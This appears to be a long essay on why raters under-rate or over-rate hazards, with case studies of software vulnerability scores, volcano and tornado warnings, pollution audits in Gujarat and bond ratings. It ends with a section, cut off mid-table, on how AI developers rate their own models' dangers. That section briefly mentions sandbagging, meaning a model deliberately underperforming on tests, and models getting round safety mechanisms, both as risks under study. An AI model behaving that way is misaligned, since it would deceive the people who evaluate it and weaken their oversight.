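A high score means that users have to install updates and vendors have to produce them and reassure customers, which gives vendors a reason to score low. At curl, severity levels also determined the rewards for people who reported flaws. But the studies of paired scores don't compare vendors facing strict deadlines with vendors facing none, so unlike the study of German banks, they can't show whether these duties lead vendors to give lower scores.

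### The NVD scores fewer flaws

Outside scores are becoming less common. Submissions of new flaws rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and the NVD has had a large backlog since early 2024. ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE program isn't up to scratch anymore* reports that Sonatype, a software security company, found that 64 per cent of 1,552 open-source flaws disclosed in 2025 had no NVD score.

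On 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that the NVD would no longer routinely score flaws that the issuer had already scored. Its staff had processed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but were still falling behind. They now give priority to certain groups of flaws, including those in critical software. NIST moved backlogged flaws published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can request a separate NVD score by email, but this requires someone to suspect that the issuer's score is wrong.

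NIST still checks some issuers' work. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) compares VulnCheck's answers with NIST's for 40 flaws, and 261 of the 320 answers (81.6 per cent) matched. For one mismatch, the NVD analyst explained that the available information left the scope unclear. The comparison counts this as a disagreement, although VulnCheck may have known something the analyst didn't.

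Fewer outside scores also make it harder to tell whether self-assigned ones are changing. By a measure that Zhang and colleagues designed to reflect what users see, 48 per cent of issuers typically differed from the NVD on at least one answer before 2025, compared with 16 per cent from February 2025 to March 2026. But this measure counts a flaw with no NVD score as agreement, so some of the drop may mean that the NVD scored fewer flaws. If vendors began to score their own flaws lower after April 2026, researchers would have fewer paired scores to detect it with.

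## What withdrawn volcano and tornado warnings do to trust

Hardly anyone outside the software business noticed when the NVD cut the curl bug's score from 9.8 to 3.3, but a public volcano warning is harder to withdraw quietly. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey (USGS), which monitors volcanoes, issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard for the area around Mammoth Lakes, a ski resort in eastern California. No eruption followed, and local people blamed the agency for ruining their business. Two years later the USGS dropped the notice and the scale it belonged to.

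People can punish a rater for a warning that comes to nothing, as happened at Mammoth Lakes. Researchers have separately tested whether people ignore the next warning, mainly through studies of tornadoes and hurricanes and through laboratory games.

### A notice that angered a town

Mammoth Lakes lies at the edge of Long Valley, a volcanic crater formed by a collapse about 760,000 years ago. In May 1980 four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 shook the area, and scientists later found that the ground in the middle of the crater had risen 25 centimetres. The same month, Mount St Helens in Washington State erupted after a series of earthquake swarms and killed 57 people. The 1982 notice was the lowest of three levels, below "watch" and "warning", and called only for closer monitoring and sensible preparations. In its hazard report that year, the USGS said nobody could determine whether the magma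 would reach the surface or solidify underground.

The USGS had no financial stake in the town's hotels. The National Research Council's *Review of the U.S. Geological Survey's Volcano Hazards Program* (2000) notes that federal law makes the agency solely responsible for warning communities about volcanoes. The town bore almost all the cost of a warning. Residents first read about the notice in a newspaper because state and federal officials were still passing it down to local officials.

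The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *A volcano near Mammoth Lakes didn't erupt in 1982* (2022) describes the aftermath of the notice. Tourism fell sharply and dozens of businesses reportedly closed. Estate agents claimed that sales had dropped by as much as half, and about 40 per cent of residents were said to have left within two years. Some of these figures came from people with a grievance, and the Los Angeles Times (1995) attributed the damage to the notice and the earthquakes together.

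Some residents retaliated against the scientists. USGS staff found threatening messages in their cars. Restaurants and hotels put up signs saying geologists were not welcome, and locals called the agency the "United States Guessing Survey". An estate agent told David Hill, who led the monitoring, that somebody might put a bomb in his car. K, the penalty a rater bears for assigning a high level, was close to zero for the USGS until the people who were losing money raised it.

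The agency's later decisions are consistent with that pressure but don't prove it had an effect. In January 1983 another large swarm hit the valley. Scientists thought it resembled the swarms before the Mount St Helens eruption and came close to raising the notice to a watch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanic Hazard Downgraded at Mammoth*, but they never did. In the spring of 1984 the USGS replaced the three levels with two, an informal and a formal alert, and that summer it declared that an eruption was not an immediate threat.

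By then earthquakes were much less frequent and the ground was deforming more slowly, so the agency had good evidence for a lower level. But it had changed the scale at nearly the same time, and residents couldn't tell how much of the downgrade was due to the volcano and how much to the new rules.

A later scale allows a rough check on the agency's judgement. In *Response Plan for Volcano Hazards in the Long Valley Caldera*, Hill, Dzurisin and colleagues (2002) set out four colours with numerical criteria and applied them to past unrest. They found that activity would have reached yellow, also labelled "watch", in May 1980 and January 1983. They don't list May 1982, when the USGS issued its notice, so by these criteria the valley was at green at the time. The USGS then issued no watch in January 1983, when the valley qualified for yellow.

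The comparison is unfair to the scientists of 1982, who lacked the two decades of measurements behind the new criteria. Green also covers fairly strong unrest, during which scientists telephone local officials, so the notice may not have been far wrong. It is harder to explain why the agency issued no watch in 1983. It may have become wary after the reaction to the notice, as some commentators think WHO did after H1N1, but the swarm may also have died down before anyone decided whether to issue one.

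Hill spent years repairing relations, travelling to the town to hand out pamphlets and talk to officials. In 2019 a USGS scientist helped run a course on volcanic crises in the town's fire station. John Ewert, a colleague of Hill's, credits this work with changing how residents saw the scientists. Nobody measured their trust, though, and residents also had evidence from the valley itself that the hazard was real. They often felt earthquakes, and carbon dioxide seeping from the ground killed one person in 1998 and three in 2006.

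### Tornado warnings and tornado deaths

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Issuing them can still be the right decision, because sheltering in a basement takes only a few minutes and a tornado can kill. But if false alarms make people less likely to take shelter the next time, forecasters ought to count that harm too.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, used data from across the United States from 1986 to 2004 to test whether false alarms increase tornado deaths and injuries. After allowing for other influences on casualties, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a much higher share of false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent, depending on how they defined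 the area and the period.

Deaths are a better measure than interview answers, but the study includes no direct observations of people ignoring warnings. Storms that are hard to forecast may produce more false alarms and also be harder for residents to see coming. If the regression doesn't fully account for such differences, its estimate of the harm from false alarms will include deaths that have another cause.

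The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and shorter notice. It reports that Simmons saw merit in the change, but he and Sutter had earlier found that the harm from false alarms and the benefit of longer notice were about equal, so moving the threshold either way would probably not have saved lives.

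### What residents believe about false alarms

Surveys can test whether people who have experienced false alarms trust warnings less, which casualty figures don't measure. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports a large regional survey that asked people how accurate they thought tornado warnings were, how much they trusted the National Weather Service, and what they would do in a hypothetical warning. People who thought the warnings were accurate tended to trust the service more, and those who trusted it were more likely to say they would take protective action. The researchers compared the answers with official records and found that people's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the warnings and tornadoes in their own area.

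Together these links form a complete cry-wolf effect, but respondents only said what they would do. A single survey also can't show which attitude came first, since someone who already distrusts the government may judge its warnings inaccurate for that reason.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reached a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio in their county. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who perceived more false alarms were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

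Perceiving false alarms probably doesn't make people more careful. People who follow the weather closely are likely to notice more false alarms and also to take shelter, which would produce the same pattern, so this finding doesn't show that false alarms are harmless. The lack of a link with counties' actual false alarm ratios is stronger evidence against the cry-wolf theory, but it comes from one region, and the ratios may vary too little there to show an effect.

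### Evacuating twice for nothing

Leaving home for a hurricane is a far greater burden than sheltering from a tornado, so people have a stronger reason to resent a false alarm. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. For *Crying Wolf* (Dow 1998), Dow, Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed shoppers less than two weeks after Fran. Their South Carolina sample included 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach.

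Of these residents, 42 per cent left for Bertha and 60 per cent left for Fran, and about three quarters made the same choice both times. If the first evacuation had discouraged many people from leaving again, fewer should have left for Fran. However, Fran was the stronger storm, and the extra danger could have hidden a modest cry-wolf effect.

Of those interviewed, 21 per cent said they wouldn't leave for the next hurricane. Only a few of them mentioned false alarms, and most thought their home was safe. Four fifths of this group had stayed for both storms, so the false alarms can't have put many willing evacuees off leaving.

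In the survey, 15 to 18 per cent of people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, while 6 to 8 per cent named the governor's office. Dow concluded that false alarms had played only a minor role in decisions to leave, but that government officials had lost a good deal of credibility. The survey supports her first conclusion better than her second, because nobody had surveyed the same people before Bertha and officials may already have had low credibility.

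### A laboratory test with icy roads

Experiments can change the false-alarm rate while keeping everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, salting cost $1,000 of play money and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. Participants could win a little real money.

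Each of the 354 students in the final analysis made decisions for 60 nights, and the temperature fell to freezing on 18 of them. A computer aid using one of four thresholds advised most groups when to salt, and half of these groups also saw the probability of freezing. The misses in this table were calculated from LeClerc's counts of advice and false alarms. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

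| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Missed freezes | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer, but students followed the aid's advice most closely at the two middle thresholds. Students at the 40 per cent threshold trusted the aid about as much as any other group did, but it hardly influenced their choices. They may have relied on their own judgement because the aid had missed 11 of the 18 freezes.

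The experiment also tested Roulston and Smith's idea that a forecaster might do better by waiting for a higher probability before issuing a warning than the costs alone would suggest. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing the probability worked better. At the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for the best possible decisions. Students also followed the advice more closely and probably trusted it more, although the difference in trust could be due to chance.

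The cry-wolf effect in this experiment was real but small. More than half the warnings were false alarms even in the best group, so the results don't show how people treat a system that is usually right. Fewer false alarms always came with more misses, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two errors. Students who lose play money also have much less at stake than a family deciding whether to leave home.

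### Why the results conflict

The studies measure different things, and trust and behaviour don't always change together. South Carolinians had little trust in their officials, yet more of them evacuated for the second storm than for the first. At the highest threshold, LeClerc's students said they trusted advice that hardly changed their decisions. A survey of attitudes can therefore find a cry-wolf effect in the same population where a study of evacuations finds none.

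The two studies also define false alarms differently. Simmons and Sutter counted official errors across whole areas, while Ripberger and colleagues started with how accurate people believed the warnings were. Many residents may not consider a warning false if a tornado touched down in the next county or the wind brought down a tree.

The hardest conflict to resolve is between the casualty figures and the surveys by Lim and colleagues. If people don't know how often local warnings fail, it is difficult to see how the failure rate could change what they do. But they may not need to know the rate to respond to it. A family that has gone down to the basement five times for nothing may look out of the window before going down a sixth time. Other survey data on tornadoes fit this explanation, because a county's actual false-alarm ratio predicted how people responded but not the ratio they perceived.

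Repeated false alarms probably weaken people's response to warnings somewhat, especially when the alarms are frequent and acting on them is a nuisance. The evidence doesn't support the fear that one or two false alarms will make people ignore the next warning, and even the casualty study found a gradual effect.

An extreme case is Carnation, a small town in Washington State, where a siren meant to warn of a dam failure repeatedly sounded by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and waited for residents who never came. One resident said she would now wait and try to find out whether an alarm was real. People had good reason to discount the siren, since none of the false alarms were based on evidence of a dam failure.

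### A false alarm is different from a downgrade

Most of this research concerns warnings that visibly failed because the tornado didn't come or the road didn't freeze. But a rater can also downgrade a hazard before the outcome is known, by announcing that new evidence points to a smaller danger. The public then sees only that the experts have changed their minds.

Lowering a hazard rating could damage trust more than a false alarm does, if people take the change as a sign of confusion. It could also damage trust less, because the rater corrects the level openly instead of leaving people to discover that nothing happened. The IAEA's advice on nuclear accidents assumes that frequent changes do harm, but evidence about tornado sirens can't confirm this.

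Few studies directly test how withdrawn volcano and tornado warnings affect trust. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates* (Burgeno, 2022) comes closest, examining how inconsistency between forecasts affects people's trust and decisions. But weather forecasts change routinely, hotels don't close because of the earlier forecast, and the changes get less publicity than a withdrawn volcano notice.

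The downgrade of asteroid 2024 YR4 from Torino level 3 to level 0 in February 2025 would have been an excellent case to study, because the evidence was public and the change was plainly correct. NASA and ESA explained it clearly, but no survey seems to have measured trust in either agency before and after, so the episode can't show whether the public took it well.

### A terrorism alert that stayed high

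Fear of losing credibility might lead a rater to hold a level down, but a rater who expects blame only for missing an attack has a reason to keep it high. In March 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, the American government introduced a five-colour terrorism alert running from green to red. The national level started at yellow, the middle colour, and never dropped below it in nine years. The government raised the whole country to orange five times in 2002 and 2003. It used red once, for flights from Britain in August 2006, and then kept air travel at orange until it abolished the system in 2011.

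The incentives resembled those of the official in the expected-cost model who loses nothing from a false alarm. An attack during a green period would have ended officials' careers, while cities and airports paid for much of the extra security. In 2003 the US Conference of Mayors estimated that the orange alert was costing cities about $70 million a week. Scientists can also face this kind of blame. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people in central Italy in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for reassuring the public beforehand. An appeal court later cleared the scientists.

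Incentives probably don't fully explain the high alert level. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, said after leaving office that his department had often been less willing than others in the government to raise the level. The department dealt with the states and cities that had to pay for an alert, so it may have felt more of K than the intelligence agencies did. There may also have been serious plots, or the precautions may have worked, so the absence of a major attack doesn't show that yellow was too high.

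Outsiders could not tell, because the colours had no published numerical thresholds and officials often gave little specific information about the threat. A level that hardly changes also gives people no reason to behave differently from one month to the next. In 2009 an official review panel found that the public had lost confidence in the system. Keeping a level high avoids the embarrassment of a downgrade, but it can also reduce the rater's credibility.

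### Ways of announcing a lower level

Giving the probability along with the advice has the best evidence behind it. Besides the road-salting results, another laboratory game found that firm recommendations to take precautions became less effective after false alarms, because they had sounded more certain than they were. Combining the recommendation with a probability kept most of the benefits of both. Stating a probability can also prepare people for a later downgrade, and the asteroid warning network used it this way for 2024 YR4.

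Giving people a probability can backfire when even a small chance justifies an expensive precaution. In an earlier version of the salting experiment, students who saw a probability of about 17 to 23 per cent salted less often than students who saw only a temperature forecast, although salting was the better choice. The number made the danger look small. Many hazards that need a public rating are less likely than that, so the rater should say both how likely the hazard is and what loss it would cause.

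Some raters can't give a probability. Hill and colleagues declined to assign probabilities to their alert colours because the last eruption in the Long Valley region was about 250 years ago and nobody had recorded the signs that preceded it. They instead published rough frequencies, with unrest strong enough for yellow expected every few years to decades and eruptions only every few centuries or more. Even before the first yellow alert, anyone who reads those figures can expect most such alerts to end without an eruption.

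There is less evidence that explaining the reasons raises trust. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on public warnings, advises telling people why a false alarm happened. This is sensible, and research on in-car warning devices has linked tolerance of false alarms to being able to recognise their cause. But in the laboratory game, explaining how the risk figures led to a recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the figures. Even if reasons don't raise trust, they let outsiders check whether the rater had evidence for the change.

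There is hardly any evidence that expiry dates protect trust, but they do address the rater's incentives. At Long Valley, yellow lapses 14 days after activity falls below its threshold, orange drops to yellow after seven days, and red drops to orange a day after an eruption stops. The delays allow for the brief lull that often comes just before an eruption. The scientist in charge can extend a level, but doesn't have to take personal responsibility for declaring the danger over. Residents can also see that the downgrade follows a rule written years earlier, which was not true in 1984.

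The terrorism alert system that replaced the colour-coded one in 2011 put an end date on every alert. From 2015 the Department of Homeland Security added general bulletins with end dates, and repeatedly replaced them as they expired. When an alert expires, the rater has to decide again whether the evidence supports the level, but a rater who fears blame for missing an attack can keep renewing the alert.

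## Outside raters chosen and paid by those they rate

A private auditor, like the consulting engineer in the dam example, is an outsider whom the rated party chooses and pays. A company can drop an auditor whose report it dislikes, an option Mammoth Lakes didn't have when the US Geological Survey issued an unwelcome volcano notice.

Two studies measured the effect of having raters chosen or paid by those they rate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories. Accounting researchers in the United States studied a change in 1974, when Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for its bond ratings and started charging the companies it rated.

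### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Each plant hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each reading was either within the legal limit or above it, so the audit worked as a two-level rating.

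The court had included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. A bad report could be expensive for the plant. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants in the study in the previous year.

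Low audit prices suggested that the safeguards weren't working. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to act on and gave them little more than a formal review.

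In terms of the expected-cost rule, an auditor who reported a violation faced a large K, the loss of future business from that plant and others like it. M, the auditor's cost of missing a violation, was small because the regulator seldom checked.

### A different way of hiring auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed system in 2009 and 2010. They included all 473 plants that the private audit scheme covered around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to the reformed system and left the other 240 in the usual one.

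| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | the plant | the researchers, at random |
| Who paid | the plant, at a negotiated price | a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | hardly anyone | engineering colleges, which re-measured a random 20 per cent |
| Reward for accuracy | none | higher or lower pay, from the second year |

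The colleges weren't allowed to audit these plants, so they weren't competing with the auditors they checked. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept average pay at 45,000 rupees per audit.

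Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the usual system, without warning the plants' auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems. The percentages for the reformed system in this table are calculated from the study's regression.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Usual system | Reformed system |
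|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. On average across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system reported levels 0.30 standard deviations below the re-measured ones, and the reform removed nearly 70 per cent of that gap.

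Auditors in the usual system tended to report airborne particle readings just under the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They put 73 per cent of plants between 112.5 and 150, and only 7 per cent above the limit. The colleges found 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above it. A reading just under the limit keeps a plant out of trouble and looks less suspicious than a very low one.

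Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some could have switched on their filters for the day and given an honest auditor a low reading. But that wouldn't put nearly three quarters of plants just below the limit, and plants in the reformed system knew their dates too. Some auditors kept making up figures under the reform, when 39 per cent of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

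Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at one in the original system. Firms changed what they reported according to who had hired them, so the reform can't have worked just by attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less under the reformed system. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the usual system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for plants at many times the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.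 The size of the fall is less certain than its direction, because it depends heavily on a few extremely high readings in the usual system. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11.

### Which changes mattered

Because each plant got all the changes as a package, the experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-measurement. The sample was too small to test them one at a time. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change needed the others, which is sensible but wasn't tested in the experiment. An auditor who got a higher fee but no checks could keep the extra money without doing better work. Checks alone would do little while plants could still pick a lenient auditor the following year, and an assigned auditor on too low a fee couldn't afford to take the samples.

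The reward for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group drifted down during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the reward began, reported pollution in that group jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, with no matching jump in the usual system. However, the auditors also saw the accuracy scores for their first-year readings, and the researchers drew new assignments for the second year. Either could explain part of the jump.

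Gujarat therefore provides little evidence of how much good it would do to change only who pays the auditor. Bond ratings are a better test, because S&P changed who paid and continued to rate the same kinds of bond.

### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A company that borrows by selling bonds is called an issuer, and a bond rating grades how likely the issuer is to repay. Unlike in the other hazard ratings described so far, a high rating means low risk. A rater who wants to please an issuer gives too high a rating, which understates the hazard.

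Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, four years before S&P did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) made use of the years when only Moody's charged issuers. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Bonds issued | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | issuers | investors | Moody's gave higher ratings |
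| mid-1974 to 1978 | issuers | issuers | no difference |

S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's after 1974. Economic changes that made bonds safer would not explain this, because Moody's ratings would have risen too and the gap would have stayed. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

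S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest. If S&P had relaxed its standards that year for some other reason, ratings should have risen for all bonds. The published version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), measures the conflict by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Fees are the more convincing measure. Doubtful borrowers have more to gain from a generous rating, but S&P also had the most to learn about them once it dealt with issuers directly, so their higher ratings could reflect better information.

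The comparison doesn't establish which ratings were right, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined how the companies fared afterwards. When an agency paid by issuers rated a company more optimistically than one paid by investors, the company tended to be more profitable later. After agencies switched to charging issuers, they also predicted defaults earlier and more accurately, relative to agencies that investors still paid. Bonsall argues that closer dealings with issuers gave the raters private information, and that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues found were better informed.

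This objection is serious, but it doesn't explain why better information would raise ratings on average, since it should lower some as well as raise others. That would happen only if S&P had previously marked companies down for what it didn't know, which is possible but needs separate evidence. Both studies could also be partly right. A rater can get better at telling strong companies from weak ones while rating high-paying clients slightly too well, much as German banks' models ranked borrowers well but underestimated their overall risk.

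Research on later ratings also suggests that fees matter. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with those from one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of a company differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In a 2011 study of complex securities, Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its more business-minded ratings team. The difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

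### The case for letting the rated party pay

Defenders of payment by the rated party argue mainly that it funds the work, gives the rater access to evidence, and is safe because the rater has a reputation to protect.

The funding argument is strongest for bonds, because investors can pass a rating on to people who haven't paid for it, while an agency can bill every issuer. The 1974 comparison doesn't show whether S&P would have survived on subscriptions. In Gujarat, though, the plants' payments didn't cover the work. Most plants wanted a passing report, and the auditor who took the fewest samples could sell one most cheaply. A fixed fee high enough to cover the measurements solved that problem, and plants could fund it through a flat charge without choosing the auditor or negotiating the price. AI developers could fund their assessors the same way.

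A rater's access depends on whether the rated party can refuse it. In Gujarat, where the regulator could close a plant that filed no audit, plants that didn't choose their auditor filed reports about as often as the others (70 per cent against 74 per cent in the first year, and 70 against 64 in the second). A bond issuer, by contrast, can decline to open its books, and Bonsall's results suggest that issuers share more with a rater they pay. Where the law doesn't guarantee access, a rater may get less evidence if someone other than the rated party pays it.

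The reputation argument is that no single fee is worth losing investors' trust. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of rating agencies, mentions this argument but notes that several papers have found that the average rating depends on who pays. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends issuer payment as giving a "stronger and less biased signal" than the alternatives. It points out that even among the mortgage securities of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often. That shows the agencies ranked the securities in the right order, but the ratings could still have understated the risk overall.

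In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues tested reputation directly in Gujarat by measuring the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen for themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution on average than the colleges found, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The firms' reports ranged from roughly unbiased to 1.5 standard deviations too low.

The accurate firms stayed in business and seem to have earned more. A firm three quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking charged about 12 per cent more than one a quarter of the way up, though with so few firms the true difference could be zero. Plants that hired the more accurate firm also had about 22 per cent fewer costly penalties. Cleaner plants probably paid extra for an auditor the regulator trusted, to set themselves apart from dirty ones. The head of the regulator said the agency knew which auditors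 were good.

An auditor can therefore attract customers with a reputation for either accuracy or leniency. In Gujarat, the plants with the most to hide could avoid the accurate auditors. By contrast, a few well-known agencies dominate bond rating, so a scandal would hurt each of them more, and issuers have fewer agencies to choose from. Even so, S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay for them.

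Auditors in Gujarat also sold plants advice on pollution control. In 2010, 44 per cent of plants in the usual system hired an environmental consultant, paying about 34,000 rupees on average, more than they paid for an audit. The reform left plants free to choose their own consultants, so an assigned auditor could still hope for that work.

### Other people who could pay

Charging investors again wouldn't make bond ratings neutral. Many investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so they too can gain from a generous one. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. Investors usually demand higher yields on bonds they consider riskier, so a neutral rater would be unlikely to favour these bonds. But an upgrade would appeal to an investor who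 wants the extra income without holding extra capital. An experiment described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) also found that participants skewed their ratings to suit the client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

The duties attached to a rating can thus bias it no matter who pays for it. They also make it harder to tell whether investors believe the rating. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) point out in *The Value of Ratings* that rules tied to ratings could move bond markets even if the ratings contained no information. The lower interest rates after S&P's switch are therefore weak evidence that investors trusted the higher ratings.

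Gujarat's regulator adopted much of the experiment's design. According to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, with random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors over a longer period. They tentatively estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but the benefit figure depends on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

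India issued national Environment Audit Rules on 29 August 2025. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises them for gaps in transparency and in who holds authority. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a summary for exam candidates, says the rules assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* calls random allocation only "possible", and argues that India also needs pooled payment, rotation of auditors and penalties for false reports. If a plant pays a randomly assigned auditor directly, it can't reward a lenient report by rehiring the auditor, but it can still haggle over the fee or delay paying it.

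## How AI developers rate the danger of their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, each wrote the scale on which they rate the danger of their own models. Each also chooses the tests, assigns the rating and decides which precautions that rating requires. They have more freedom than a factory in Gujarat, which could choose a lenient auditor but not the legal limit on its smoke, or Boeing, which had to rate MCAS using categories that regulators recognised.

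Anthropic published the first of these scales in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. The scales rate what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer can assign a high level before anyone is harmed.

### Three scales

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could create new ways. OpenAI rates each model separately for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert make a highly dangerous new one.

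OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

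OpenAI does not assign a level to some dangers. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists several that OpenAI calls "research categories" because it is still working out how to test for them. They include sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, and getting round safety mechanisms. A model could become much better at either without being rated High or Critical.

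Anthropic used to organise its policy around AI Safety Levels, which were packages of safeguards. A model that reached a given capability threshold needed the next package up. Since a February 2026 rewrite, notes on these levels have been in an appendix. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July concentrates on risk reports, outside review of those reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

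Anthropic still uses thresholds for particular dangers. For chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 covers serious help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones that could do far more damage. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer have traditionally made the final decisions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no stake in the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers.

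Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed the definitions to the threats that it thought needed the strictest controls. That left less serious dangers without a level, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, reaching a tracked level leads to a proportionate assessment and safeguards.

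| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
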